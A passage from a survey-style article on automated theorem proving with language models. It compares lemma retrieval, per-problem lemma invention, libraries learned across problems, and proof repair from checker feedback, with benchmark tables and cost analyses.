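Extra attempts cannot explain this gain, since the prover solved more problems in 8 rounds with retrieval than in 32 rounds without it. On 50 of the research-level Mathlib theorems, the standard mode raised the number solved from 23 to 41 and cut the cost by 22 percent, presumably because successful runs ended sooner.

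Retrieval helped less with olympiad problems. The standard mode solved 31 of 60 instead of 24, and cost 40 percent more on the easier half and 88 percent more on the harder half. These problems probably depend more on finding a clever argument than on knowing a particular theorem. Category theory is the opposite case because it has a large vocabulary of abstract definitions. In *LeanCat* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 7.5 percent of medium-difficulty category theory problems without library search and 17.5 percent with it. It solved none of the hardest problems without search.

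The choice of retriever made less difference than having one at all. LeanGraphSearch's first 100 results included 12 percentage points more of the right entries than LeanSearch v2's. Yet in standard mode, the prover solved 71 FATE-H problems after 32 rounds with LeanGraphSearch, compared with 70 with LeanSearch v2. The gap was wider after 16 rounds, at 69 to 61, so better ranking mainly helped the prover solve problems sooner.

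### Agents that can search the library's files

Without retrieval, the provers in these experiments had to rely on what they had memorized of Mathlib. A proof agent can usually search the library's files itself, which seems to remove much of the benefit of a dedicated retriever.

*Lean Finder V2* (2026) tests this on FATE-H with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Sonnet 5. The baseline agent could search Mathlib's files with grep, a standard text-search tool. The next table compares the result with the two earlier ones.

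| Prover | Baseline search | Solved by baseline | Solved with a retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 rounds | None | 4% | 20% (LeanSearch v2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 32 rounds | None | 47% | 75% (LeanGraphSearch) |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | Files | 34% | 39% (Lean Finder V2) |

Two weaker retrievers lowered Claude Code's success rate. With the original Lean Finder, for example, it fell to 31 percent. The agents had equal budgets, and an agent that spends part of its budget reading unhelpful search results has less left for the proof. The search cost in the last section's library calculation can therefore mean fewer completed proofs as well as higher bills.

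The table doesn't isolate the effect of file search, because the models and budgets also differ. *AutoformBench* (2026) comes closer by removing tools one at a time from the same agents. With every tool available, a Gemini model and GPT-5.6 Sol solved between 36 and 45 of 72 advanced mathematics problems. Removing Loogle, which searches Mathlib for statements of a given form, made little difference as long as the agents could still search files. With file tools alone and no way to run Lean, each model solved one problem. Loogle doesn't search by meaning, so a tool that does, such as Lean Finder V2, might still help.

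The retriever made almost no difference in *VERITAS* (2026) either. Removing it changed the number of solved theorems by at most two, out of more than 200, with either Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna. According to the paper, the system's components offer overlapping routes to a proof, so when one is missing, another can often make up for it. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested an agent on 100 Putnam competition problems and found that search helped, but less than error feedback or a memory of earlier attempts. The agent could search the web as well as Mathlib, so better access to lemmas may not account for all of the gain from search.

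*WybeCoder* (2026) added two search tools to its software verification agents, which increased the amount of computation without raising the success rate. Retrieval might seem more necessary in software verification, since each project has its own lemmas. The tools were added because early experiments suggested that the agents failed when they did not know Lean's standard library well enough.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, chose not to use a learned retriever for seL4, an operating-system kernel with proofs in Isabelle. They argue that when developers add a new module, the existing library often has no comparable proofs, and that poor retrieval can make a model's proofs worse. Their system proved up to 77.6 percent of the seL4 test theorems. It still uses lemma retrieval when its own proof search fails, by calling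 Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that scans the library for relevant lemmas and tries to finish the proof automatically. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on existing seL4 proofs, from which it could learn many of the project's lemmas.

Gao and colleagues anticipated that strong agents might not need a good retriever, since an agent can reword its queries or reprove a lemma it fails to find. They argue that retrieval would still lead to shorter proofs that reuse existing results, a benefit that success rates do not measure.

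The tests on Mathlib may also understate how much retrieval helps with other libraries. Mathlib is public, and models have learned much of it in training, so an agent that can recall part of a lemma's name can find the lemma with grep. An agent would not have this prior knowledge of a private or very new library, and searching by meaning might matter more there.

### Inventing lemmas for one problem

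If no library contains the right lemma, the system has to come up with it. Prover Agent, whose theory the last section examined, does this with small models of seven or eight billion parameters. A general reasoning model writes a proof in prose, and a specialized prover model turns it into Lean. If 50 drafts fail, the prover takes the one with the fewest errors and revises it up to 50 times using the checker's feedback.

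The reasoning model then proposes three lemmas, again in prose. Baba and colleagues give the example of proving that n² + an is even whenever a is odd, where the cases a = 1 and a = 3 may suggest a method even if neither appears in the final proof. A third model translates each lemma's statement into Lean, without a proof, and tries again if Lean finds an error in the statement. The prover gets 10 drafts and 10 revisions for each lemma, then returns to the theorem for another 50 drafts and 50 revisions with the proved lemmas in its prompt. A full run therefore uses 260 attempts: 100 on the theorem, 60 on the lemmas and 100 more on the theorem.

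| Benchmark | Prover model | Before lemmas | After lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 82.0% (100 attempts) | 82.8% (260 attempts) |
| miniF2F | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 85.7% (100 attempts) | 86.5% (260 attempts) |
| miniF2F | Both, sharing the budget | 86.9% (100 attempts) | 88.1% (260 attempts) |
| PutnamBench | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 20 of 659 (40 attempts) | 25 of 659 (110 attempts) |

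These gains are small. On miniF2F's 244 test problems they amount to two or three more proofs. They also combine the effect of the lemmas with that of 160 extra attempts (70 on PutnamBench). The best evidence that the lemmas themselves helped is that success had levelled off before the system introduced them, so more attempts of the same kind would probably have added little.

Prover Agent also outperformed Goedel-Prover-V2 alone at nearly equal budgets. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 85.2 percent of miniF2F with 256 attempts and 22 PutnamBench problems with 128. But this lead can't be attributed to lemmas alone, because Prover Agent also adds prose proofs and repeated revision, and it had already passed 85.2 percent on miniF2F before using any lemmas.

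Baba and colleagues describe one problem in which a lemma, the special case n = 3, clearly changed the model's approach. With the lemma in the prompt, the model addressed that case, soon turned to induction and completed the proof. Without it, the model took longer to reach induction and then failed to work out the details.

Prover Agent's lemmas might all be true and still not be enough to prove the theorem. Other systems start with an outline of the whole proof, so that proving its parts proves the theorem. In Draft, Sketch, and Prove (2023), a language model turns a prose proof into a formal outline with gaps, and an automatic prover tries to fill them. According to Baba and colleagues, this raised the success rate on miniF2F from 20.9 to 39.3 percent. A later system, POETRY, works recursively. It marks each gap with a placeholder, then treats the gap as a new theorem with its own outline,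 and continues until the pieces are small enough to prove. Hilbert, by Varambally and colleagues, also builds formal proofs recursively, using informal reasoning to guide how it divides the problem.

The checker can accept an outline that still has gaps, but some of the steps left to prove may be false, as in the last section's example of 2 < 5. Baba and colleagues object that the model has to work out the whole strategy at the start, and that such systems often depend on much larger models to do this.

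Seed-Prover (2025), by Chen and colleagues, collects the lemmas it proves in a shared pool and uses them as it refines its proofs, so a lemma can remain useful after the attempt that produced it has failed. (The next section covers libraries that persist from one problem to the next.) Baba and colleagues report that Seed-Prover solved 99.6 percent of miniF2F and five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They list its number of attempts as unknown, and the scores do not show how much the pool contributed. With only one problem left unsolved, miniF2F is almost useless for comparing the strongest systems.

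### Giving the system the right lemmas

A prover may have a low success rate because it cannot find the right lemmas or because it cannot use them. An oracle experiment can help distinguish these causes by giving the prover information it would normally have to find itself. In *Cobblestone*, Kasibatla, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments with a Rocq prover that reuses the working parts of failed proofs.

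Cobblestone first runs CoqHammer, a tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, on the whole theorem. If that fails, it prompts GPT-4 for four complete proofs. Rocq normally stops at the first error in a proof, so Cobblestone replaces each faulty part with a placeholder and continues, to find the branches that work. It then runs CoqHammer on the gaps. For any that remain, it prompts GPT-4 for new proofs, up to 20 in total.

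Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone on 100 theorems from CoqGym, a collection of older Rocq projects, and 100 from coq-wigderson, a newer project that verifies a graph-coloring algorithm. Cobblestone proved 48 of the CoqGym theorems and 38 of the coq-wigderson theorems. GPT-4 proved 25 and 19 when given 20 attempts to write a complete proof of each theorem. Without CoqHammer, Cobblestone proved only 25 and 16, no better than GPT-4. CoqHammer alone proved 30 and 27. Splitting the theorems up helped mainly because it produced pieces that CoqHammer could prove.

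In the oracle experiments, the prompt included information taken from the human-written proofs. One version included the lemmas the human proof used. Another also included the opening steps of that proof, up to where the proof split into subgoals.

| Help given to Cobblestone | CoqGym | coq-wigderson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 38% |
| The right lemmas | 50% | 43% |
| The right lemmas and the first split | 47% | 52% |
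| Proved by at least one of the three versions | 58% | 55% |

The paper's highest figure, 58 percent, comes from the last row, which combines three runs. Some of the increase would probably have occurred without any help, since GPT-4's output varies from run to run. On CoqGym, the version with the right lemmas proved six theorems that ordinary Cobblestone had missed, but failed on four that the ordinary version had proved. A fairer baseline would combine three ordinary runs.

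Supplying the lemmas added only two percentage points on CoqGym and five on coq-wigderson, and at least half the theorems in each set remained unproved. This suggests that finding lemmas was not the main obstacle for this system, and that even a perfect retriever might not have helped much. One reason is that ordinary Cobblestone already includes earlier lemmas from the same file in some of its prompts, so it often had useful ones. Newer models may also make better use of the lemmas they are given than GPT-4, which is an old model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained far more from LeanGraphSearch's imperfect results, although on different problems and from a baseline with no lemmas in its prompt.

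Structure was a bigger obstacle on coq-wigderson, where adding the first split raised the success rate from 43 to 52 percent. It brought no gain on CoqGym, possibly because GPT-4 had seen CoqGym's proofs in training and so needed an outline less. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before coq-wigderson first appeared in March 2022. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest leakage as a possible reason why Cobblestone's repeated splitting also added less on CoqGym, but the two sets contain different kinds of theorems, which could also explain the difference.

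Lemmas that suit a human proof may not suit a model, which may find a different proof. In some *AutoformBench* runs, agents could consult a textbook's proof. Some of these agents benefited from the way the book broke the argument down, while some agents without the book found shorter arguments that were better suited to Lean.

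## Experiments on libraries learned across problems

The provers in the last section either searched a library that people had written or invented lemmas for a single problem. A prover that kept its lemmas and used them on later problems might improve as it solves more problems. Several research groups have built provers with this aim since 2023, but researchers disagree about whether the stored lemmas caused the reported gains. Building a library takes computation, and extra computation can raise a prover's score even if the library is useless.

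### LEGO-Prover

*LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a system for Isabelle in which two groups of processes share a growing library. One group, the provers, works on the benchmark problems. ChatGPT breaks a prose proof into steps and writes requests, which are statements of lemmas that might help. The system retrieves a few stored lemmas that resemble the requests or the problem, and ChatGPT then writes a complete Isabelle file, placing any lemmas it needs before the main proof. Every lemma that Isabelle accepts goes into the library.

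Lemmas written this way tend to fit only one problem, so the evolver processes try to make them more general. They pick a stored lemma and have ChatGPT vary it in one of four ways, for example by replacing a number with a parameter. They also try to prove outstanding requests. Isabelle checks each result, and a text comparison removes near copies. A full run cost about $300. The library grew to 22,532 lemmas, 89 percent of them from the evolver.

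LEGO-Prover solved 50.0 percent of miniF2F's test problems when given human-written prose proofs. The paper compares this with 39.3 percent for Draft, Sketch, and Prove, the outline-based system described in the last section. The gain was much smaller in a direct test of the library. With 50 attempts at each development problem, the system solved 50.4 percent with the library and evolver and 47.1 percent without them, a difference of eight problems. Removing the evolver also greatly reduced computation, because eight of every eleven processes normally ran it.

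The LEGO-Prover paper reports that retrieved lemmas helped with 24 percent of 135 solved problems inspected by hand. In about half of these cases, ChatGPT copied the lemma into its proof. One copied lemma, x + 1/(2x) ≥ √2 for positive x, was the inequality in the problem with its terms rearranged. In the other cases, ChatGPT wrote a new lemma modelled on the old one. For instance, it used a stored formula for the product of 4k from k = 1 to n as the pattern for a formula about the product of (ak + a)/(ak), which solved a contest problem.

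### Counting use and reuse

A library is worth keeping only if its lemmas help with more than one problem. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish use from reuse. A lemma is used if it appears in at least one successful proof, and reused n times if it appears in n + 1 such proofs. They reran LEGO-Prover with five newer models and checked each successful proof for the full text of the retrieved lemmas (verbatim use) and for their names (use by name). The table gives the counts by name, summed over three runs.

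| Model | Lemmas in the prompts | Named in at least one proof | Named in two or more proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 54 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 583 | 47 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 231 | 3 |

The models named 346 lemmas in their proofs, but they named only four of them in more than one proof. Only one lemma appeared verbatim in two proofs. The logs of the original 2023 experiments also show little reuse. Of 1,233 retrieved lemmas, the system reused one verbatim and six by name.

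These counts miss cases where a model adapts a stored lemma, as with the product formula. To catch them, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues defined a score for the "soft use" of a lemma L in a proof P:

```
soft use(L, P)  =  length of longest common subsequence of L and P
                   -----------------------------------------------
                                    length of L
```

The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A score of 1 means that all of the lemma's tokens appear in the proof in the same order, possibly with other text in between. One lemma with a score of 0.96 gives a formula for the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n, which few other problems are likely to need.

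A lemma counts as softly reused if it scores above a chosen threshold in the proofs of two different problems. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of solved problems with such a lemma was within one standard deviation of zero. At the threshold where soft reuse disappeared, 30 to 40 percent of solved problems still showed soft use. The score can miss a lemma that the model has heavily paraphrased, so the researchers also compared meanings with an embedding model. Lemmas typically resembled one proof much more closely than any other.

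The way LEGO-Prover creates lemmas helps explain this. In the original experiments, 71 percent of the lemmas that ChatGPT copied into proofs had started as requests, so the system had produced them for a particular problem. Much of the evolver's useful output therefore came from extra work on the test problems, as in Prover Agent.

### The comparison at equal cost

One LEGO-Prover attempt takes 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by Draft, Sketch, and Prove, but the original comparison gave both systems the same number of attempts. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues instead stopped LEGO-Prover when it had used about as much computation as Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They measured computation by the price of input and output tokens, or by the total number of tokens for open models. They also added LEGO-Prover's routines for repairing faulty proof steps to Draft, Sketch, and Prove.

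| Model (share of miniF2F test set) | LEGO-Prover, full run | Draft, Sketch, and Prove | LEGO-Prover at matched cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (20%) | 29.3% for $125 | 23.1% for $23 | 23.8% for $23 |
| o3-mini (10%) | 27.8% for $218 | 19.4% for $17 | 15.3% for $17 |
| Qwen3-14B (10%) | 30.6% for 109M tokens | 20.8% for 7M | 15.3% for 7M |
| GPT-4o mini (all) | 25.8% for $70 | 35.9% for $12 | 17.5% for $12 |
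| Llama 3.1 8B (all) | 29.0% for 243M tokens | 8.2% for 41M | 15.7% for 39M |

With GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover's lead shrank from six percentage points to less than one, which is within the variation between runs. The baseline did better with o3-mini, Qwen3 and GPT-4o mini, although the first two results come from only about 24 problems each. LEGO-Prover did unusually badly with GPT-4o mini, falling behind the baseline even when it spent nearly six times as much. Rewording its prompts made no difference on a small sample of problems.

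Stopping LEGO-Prover early could be unfair to it, because its library needs time to grow. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore also let the baseline run until it had used as much computation as a full LEGO-Prover run, except with o3-mini, which was too expensive. The baseline generally did as well as LEGO-Prover or better, but again not with Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta. With that model, the extra computation closed more than half of the gap, but LEGO-Prover stayed ahead.

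Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested whether the library explained this lead by blocking LEGO-Prover from passing lemmas between problems, leaving the rest of the system and its budget unchanged. It solved 30.9 percent of the problems without sharing lemmas and 29.0 percent with sharing. Since blocking reuse did no harm, the advantage with Llama 3.1 must come from something else. They suspect that this model is better at refining existing text than at writing a proof from scratch, but they did not test the idea.

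Reuse doesn't guarantee a benefit either. The same study examined AgentOptimizer, which builds a library of Python functions for solving math problems. AgentOptimizer reused its functions, but with GPT-4o it solved 64.2 percent of a set of geometry problems at a cost of $11.22, while a baseline without a library solved 66.3 percent for $1.28. The study concludes that earlier evaluations were flawed but leaves open whether a better system could learn a useful library.

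### How DreamProver learns its lemmas

*DreamProver*, published in April 2026, describes an attempt to build such a system. Xujie Si co-wrote both this paper and the critical study. Unlike LEGO-Prover, DreamProver learns its library from one set of problems and is tested on others. It runs five learning cycles, each with a "wake" stage that collects material for lemmas and a "sleep" stage that turns it into a small library.

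The library starts empty. In the wake stage, a language model tries to prove each training theorem directly, with the current library in its prompt. If it succeeds, the system saves the theorem, since it may lead to a more advanced lemma. If it fails, the model outlines a proof and the system treats the gaps as new theorems, as POETRY does, up to three levels deep. To check that the pieces fit together, the system tries to rebuild the full proof from the outline and the new theorems.

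The sleep stage then has four steps:

1. **Clustering.** A model describes each collected theorem in words, including its subject, its difficulty and related results. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups the theorems whose descriptions an embedding model rates as similar.
2. **Abstraction.** For each group, the model proposes more general lemmas that could help prove the theorems in it. The system keeps a proposal only if its logical structure is close enough to that of at least one theorem in the group.
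3. **Pruning.** The system discards proposals that nearly duplicate an existing lemma. When the library is full, it also removes the lemmas that recent wake stages used least.
4. **Verification.** The model has to prove each remaining proposal in Lean before it can enter the library.

The resulting library for each area of mathematics has fewer than 100 lemmas and fits into every prompt, so DreamProver needs no retriever. Many of the lemmas are classical results. For example, the library for inequalities includes Nesbitt's inequality, a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2 for positive a, b and c.

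The researchers tested the design on 154 inequalities with GPT-5.3-Codex as the model:

| Version | Inequalities solved |
|---|---|
| Full DreamProver | 104 |
| One learning pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One learning pass and no clustering | 53 |
| No library | 55 |
| One learning pass with retrieval, similar to LEGO-Prover | 61 |

Without clustering and repeated cycles, the library did not help. About two-thirds of the full library's benefit came from one of the three test sets, 567NEQ, where the number of problems solved rose from 23 to 55 out of 92.

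DreamProver also used its lemmas on many test theorems:

| Area | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used on test theorems | Total uses | Proved theorems that used a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

The paper reports that 58 percent of lemmas were reused, and that they appeared in the proofs of 71 percent of all proved theorems. The 58 percent is the average of the three areas; counting all 155 lemmas together gives 54 percent. Here a lemma counts as reused if it appears in at least one test proof. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues required two proofs in their analysis of LEGO-Prover, but they counted a single use as reuse for AgentOptimizer because its functions came from separate training problems. The same reasoning applies to DreamProver.

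The inequality library would also pass the stricter test. Its 35 lemmas contributed to 71 proofs, so some must have helped with several theorems. The evidence is weaker in the other areas. In number theory, 29 lemmas were used only 37 times in total, so at least 21 of them were used just once.

### DreamProver's costs and test problems

The paper mainly compares DreamProver with Hilbert, the recursive prover from the last section, which keeps no library from one problem to the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, DreamProver solved 104 of the inequalities and Hilbert solved 89. DreamProver also solved 37 number theory problems to Hilbert's 16, and 26 combinatorics problems to Hilbert's 17. The systems had different settings, and Hilbert could divide a problem twice, while DreamProver could do so only once during the test. Hilbert also used more output tokens, so DreamProver's higher scores did not come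 from using more tokens on the test problems.

The paper reports using 48 percent fewer output tokens than Hilbert on average, but this figure excludes training. It reports the training tokens separately, so those used on the 100 training problems in each area can be divided among the test theorems. The next table shows the result, with Hilbert's output tokens per theorem set to 1.

| Area | DreamProver without training | DreamProver with training |
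|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Number theory | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| Combinatorics | 0.55 | 1.43 |

When the tokens used in training are included, most of DreamProver's saving disappears for inequalities and number theory, and it uses more tokens than Hilbert in combinatorics. The developers point out that each library needs to be learned only once. According to the break-even formula in the theory section, the combinatorics library would save as many tokens as its training used after about 85 theorems, twice the number in the test. These figures also exclude input tokens, which Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted, and DreamProver uses extra input tokens because it has to include its library in every prompt.

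Still, extra computation is a much less likely explanation here than it was for LEGO-Prover. Training adds only about 37 percent to the output tokens that DreamProver uses on the test inequalities. For extra computation to explain the gain, the version without a library would have to raise its score from 55 to 104 with that much more computation. The researchers did not run this comparison or report token counts for the ablation.

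A weak baseline may be a bigger problem. GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 56 inequalities with 32 attempts at each, and DreamProver without its library solved about as many. Hilbert combined GPT-5.3-Codex with a specialized prover and solved 89 without a lasting library. DreamProver's library may therefore help partly by making up for a simple search method. Testing Hilbert with the same library would show how much of the benefit remains in a stronger system.

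How similar the training problems are to the test problems also matters. The training inequalities come from the same 2024 project as MO-INT, one of the three test sets, and the paper reports no search for near duplicates. In machine learning theory, DreamProver was trained and tested on problems from the same two Lean libraries, sorted by the length of their known proofs. It solved 95 of 122 test problems, while GPT-5.3-Codex alone solved 59. Because the baseline had neither the library nor the step of breaking problems into parts, the difference combines the effects of both.

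Some of the learned lemmas aren't new. The number theory library includes the infinitude of primes, which is already in Mathlib. In such cases DreamProver has learned which known facts are worth giving the model. This can be useful, but a model might be able to list the standard inequalities without any training problems. Comparing the library with such a list would show what the five learning cycles add. By contrast, one lemma in the geometry library is about ten points in a very specific figure and probably has few uses beyond the problem it came from.

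### A test with near duplicates removed

In *ProofEvolve*, Ye, Guan and colleagues (2026) screened their test problems much more carefully. They started with 20,554 theorems from Lean Workbook, a collection of competition-style problems, and found that almost half were duplicates or near duplicates. After removing these, they set aside 1,000 theorems for testing. Five Claude models then compared each test theorem with its 64 closest matches in the library. The researchers dropped a theorem if at least two models flagged it as a near duplicate, which left 744.

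To build the library, Qwen3.5, an open model, tried once to prove each of the other 9,968 theorems. Lean accepted 5,546 of its proofs. The model then tried once to prove each test theorem, with or without proofs from the library in its prompt.

| Proofs in the prompt | Test theorems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.5% |
| 8 chosen at random | 49.6% |
| 8 most relevant | 53.4% |
| 64 most relevant | 54.8% |

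The random proofs made no difference, so the gain comes from the relevance of the other proofs and not from having examples in the prompt. In 92 percent of the cases where relevant proofs turned a failure into a success, the new proof was not a copy of any proof in the prompt. In this experiment, the model could only adapt the proofs of stored theorems, not call the theorems by name. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for this kind of soft reuse in LEGO-Prover and did not find it.

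The gain of about four percentage points is small for the computation it required. Building the library took about five hours on 128 GPUs and nearly 9,600 proof attempts. Those attempts could instead have given each test theorem about 13 more tries, which might well have solved more theorems, but Ye and colleagues did not test this. The computation would be easier to justify if the library served many more problems. A library of only 1,000 proofs provided most of the benefit with a fraction of the computation, raising the success rate by 3.3 points.

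Ye and colleagues also tested a prover that does call stored results in later proofs. They created artificial families of theorems in which later theorems depend on earlier ones. The prover solved 19.8 percent of the theorems when it kept its library and 7.3 percent when they emptied the library before each theorem. This shows that reusing stored results helps when problems are certain to share lemmas, which is seldom true of benchmark problems.

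In another experiment, on 60 olympiad-level problems, the prover solved 32 on average when it could reuse results it had already proved, but only 14 when it could not, with the same compute budget. The reused results could come from the current problem as well as from earlier ones, so the drop does not isolate the effect of learning across problems.

### Libraries for software, hardware and research

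Competition problems are usually written to stand alone, so they have less in common than programs do and are a poor place to look for shared lemmas. *VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a library for verifying software in Lean, built from 4,191 programs outside the test benchmarks. A lemma about a program's code is useful only if later programs contain the same code, so the system generalizes the code first and then the lemmas about it.

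One program, for example, sorts integers by their last digit. The system extracts the step that inserts a number into a sorted list, then replaces "last digit" with an arbitrary sorting key. It makes the same change to the lemma that insertion neither loses nor duplicates elements, and Lean checks the new proof. If another program has produced an overlapping function, the system merges the two functions and updates the lemmas that depend on them.

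The finished library, built on programs separate from the test problems, has 1,609 code declarations and 3,239 theorems. On three benchmarks, it raised the average success rate from 63.0 to 73.0 percent and cut the average time per task by 13.2 percent. Adding a second library, learned from tasks similar to those in each benchmark, raised the success rate to 78.5 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also compared learned libraries with human-written supporting theorems on VeriSoftBench, whose tasks come from whole software repositories. When they removed the human-written theorems, three models solved an average of 56.3 percent of the tasks. The learned library raised the average to 77.0 percent. One of the models, GLM 5.2, solved 81.0 percent with the learned library and 84.0 percent with the human-written theorems.

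In hardware verification, the benefit was mainly shorter proofs and less verification time. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stored both general theorems about circuits and written advice on when to use them. For example, the advice drawn from one type of adder is to apply a stored theorem about carried digits instead of working through the circuit step by step. The system proved all 63 test tasks and a plain agent proved 58, but the two differed in more than the library. In an ablation, the accumulated knowledge shortened proofs by 16.3 percent and verification time by 23.2 percent.

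*SkillEvoLean* (2026) describes a system that stores only written advice on proving theorems and revises it after studying earlier attempts. The paper reports consistent gains on miniF2F, PutnamBench and recent olympiad problems. Such advice could help even when problems share no lemmas, although the paper notes that the quality of the advice depends on how varied the training problems are.

A library devoted to one research topic can also make a large difference. *GenLimitLib* (2026) tested a Lean library on the theory of language generation, using results from recent papers. Provers succeeded in 79 of 100 runs with the library and 48 without it. They succeeded in 81 when given only the relevant part of the library, so finding the right lemmas was not the main difficulty. The library helped most with theorems that depended heavily on earlier work. For two of these theorems, around 90 percent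 of what the successful proofs relied on came from the library.

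## Experiments on repairing proofs from checker feedback

A library supplies lemmas before a model starts a proof, whereas checker feedback comes after an attempt has failed. As the theory section showed, even feedback that says only whether a proof is right or wrong can make many attempts unnecessary. Experiments can test whether error messages add anything to that verdict, and whether revising a failed proof works better than using the same computation on new attempts.

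The models in *AutoformBench* did very badly when they could not run Lean. However, this took away both Lean's pass-or-fail verdict and its messages, so the result doesn't show how much the messages alone help.

### What the checker returns

Gupta, Limperg and Ghai, in *Tool-Assisted Multi-Turn Theorem Proving with LLMs*, a study done at Amazon, give an example of a repair. The task is to prove that if √(19 + 3y) = 7, then y = 10. The model first writes an outline with three claims, 19 + 3y = 49, 3y = 30 and y = 10, and puts a placeholder where each proof belongs. Lean accepts the outline and reports three unproved goals. The model then fills in the proofs, and Lean returns two errors, both at line 13, column 68:

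```
unknown constant 'Real.sqrt_sq_eq_iff'
tactic 'rewrite' failed, equality or iff proof expected
```

The model had made up the name of a lemma. It then switched to `Real.sq_sqrt`, which exists, and completed the proof. The second message resulted from the first, because Lean cannot rewrite an expression using a lemma it cannot find. A model that treated the second message as a separate error might waste its next attempt trying to fix it.

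Besides errors and open goals, feedback can include counterexamples, which show that a goal is false and not merely unproved. Some proof assistants have tools that look for them.

The simplest way to use feedback is to put the failed proof and its errors into the next prompt. Baldur (2023), an early system for Isabelle, paired a model that wrote whole proofs with one that used the error message to rewrite a failed proof. In *APOLLO*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) credit Baldur with showing that this significantly improves a model's ability to correct its errors.

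Developers can also use feedback in training. Training for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 (2024) rewarded proofs that Lean accepted. Such a reward usually indicates only success or failure, without the detail of an error message. The system also used Lean's feedback to guide a search through partial proofs. Goedel-Prover-V2 (2025) had more direct practice in repair, because its training included examples of self-correction, in which the model proposes a proof, reads Lean's response and revises the proof.

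Extra independent attempts help a prover as strong as Goedel-Prover-V2 only a little. Ospanov and colleagues report that its 8-billion-parameter version solved 83.3 percent of miniF2F's test problems with 32 attempts at each and 84.9 percent with 128, a difference of four problems. A revision method is worth the compute only if it raises the solve rate faster than extra attempts do.

### Revising compared with starting again

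Gupta and colleagues gave three models eight attempts at each miniF2F problem. The attempts were independent in one condition and sequential in the other, where the prompt included all the earlier attempts and Lean's messages.

Claude 3.7, a large general-purpose model, did considerably better when making attempts in sequence, while Qwen3-8B, a small one, did slightly worse. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a specialized prover, solved many problems on its first attempt but hardly any after that, and it often responded to error messages with incoherent text. The researchers suspect that its training, which consisted mainly of single attempts, had not prepared it to use feedback from a checker.

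They then trained Qwen3-8B to use feedback. They trained it first on 120,000 complete proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, then on 75,000 proofs divided into stages, from an outline full of placeholders to the finished version. Finally, they added 27,000 examples of error correction. For 12,000 of these, they had another model insert a mistake into a correct proof, and Lean supplied the error message.

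| Version of Qwen3-8B | Feedback and budget | miniF2F problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8 attempts in sequence | 6% |
| Trained on complete proofs only | 8 attempts in sequence | 38.9% |
| Fully trained | 8 in sequence, whole history in the prompt | 50.4% |
| Fully trained | 8 in sequence, latest attempt only | 58.6% |
| Fully trained | 4 separate runs of 8, latest attempt only | 68.9% |

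The version trained only on complete proofs did better with eight independent attempts than with eight in sequence, so feedback did not help a model that had not been trained to use it. The fully trained version, when given only its latest attempt, solved more problems with eight attempts in sequence than the other versions did with 32 independent ones.

Four runs of eight sequential attempts also clearly beat 32 independent attempts by the same model. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the independent attempts, because training had taught the model to begin with an unfinished outline, which counts as a failure if there is no second turn. On the other hand, the sequential attempts probably used less compute, because the model wrote its long plan only in the first turn and kept its later reasoning short.

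The experiment also doesn't show how much the error messages themselves matter. The model saw both the failed proof and the messages when revising, and Gupta and colleagues did not test a version that saw only the failed proof. They did find that training on error correction increased the number of later successes that came from fixing a real error rather than filling in a placeholder.

### Cutting out the failing parts

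A long proof may fail because of one bad line, and rewriting all of it risks breaking the parts that work. APOLLO keeps those parts and repairs the rest:

1. **Writing.** A language model writes a complete Lean proof.
2. **Correcting syntax.** Fixed rules correct common slips, such as keywords from the previous version of Lean.
3. **Isolating errors.** APOLLO divides the proof into nested blocks and runs Lean to locate the errors. It deletes a faulty line if the surrounding block might work without it, and removes a sub-proof that is malformed throughout. If a block is valid but leaves goals open, it inserts `sorry`. It repeats this until Lean reports no errors, only placeholders.
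4. **Trying automatic tactics.** APOLLO runs a series of Lean's built-in tactics on each placeholder.
5. **Asking the model again.** Each remaining placeholder becomes a separate lemma, together with its local hypotheses. The model gets 32 attempts at it, and APOLLO repairs these in the same way, up to a set depth of recursion.
6. **Reassembling.** APOLLO puts the pieces back together and checks that no placeholder remains.

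In one example, the task is to prove that a² + b² = 369, given that ab = 180 and 2(a + b) = 54. OpenAI's o4-mini used a correct method. It squared a + b = 27 to get 729, then subtracted 2ab = 360 to get 369. But three steps failed in Lean. In one of them, the model tried to replace `a * b` with 180 inside `2 * a * b`. Lean parses that expression as `(2 * a) * b`, which does not contain `a * b`, so the replacement failed. The tactic `linarith`, which handles linear arithmetic, proved all three steps, and APOLLO did not need to call the model again.

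The miniF2F results below show the number of attempts per problem in brackets. For APOLLO, this number is an average that includes attempts at the separate lemmas.

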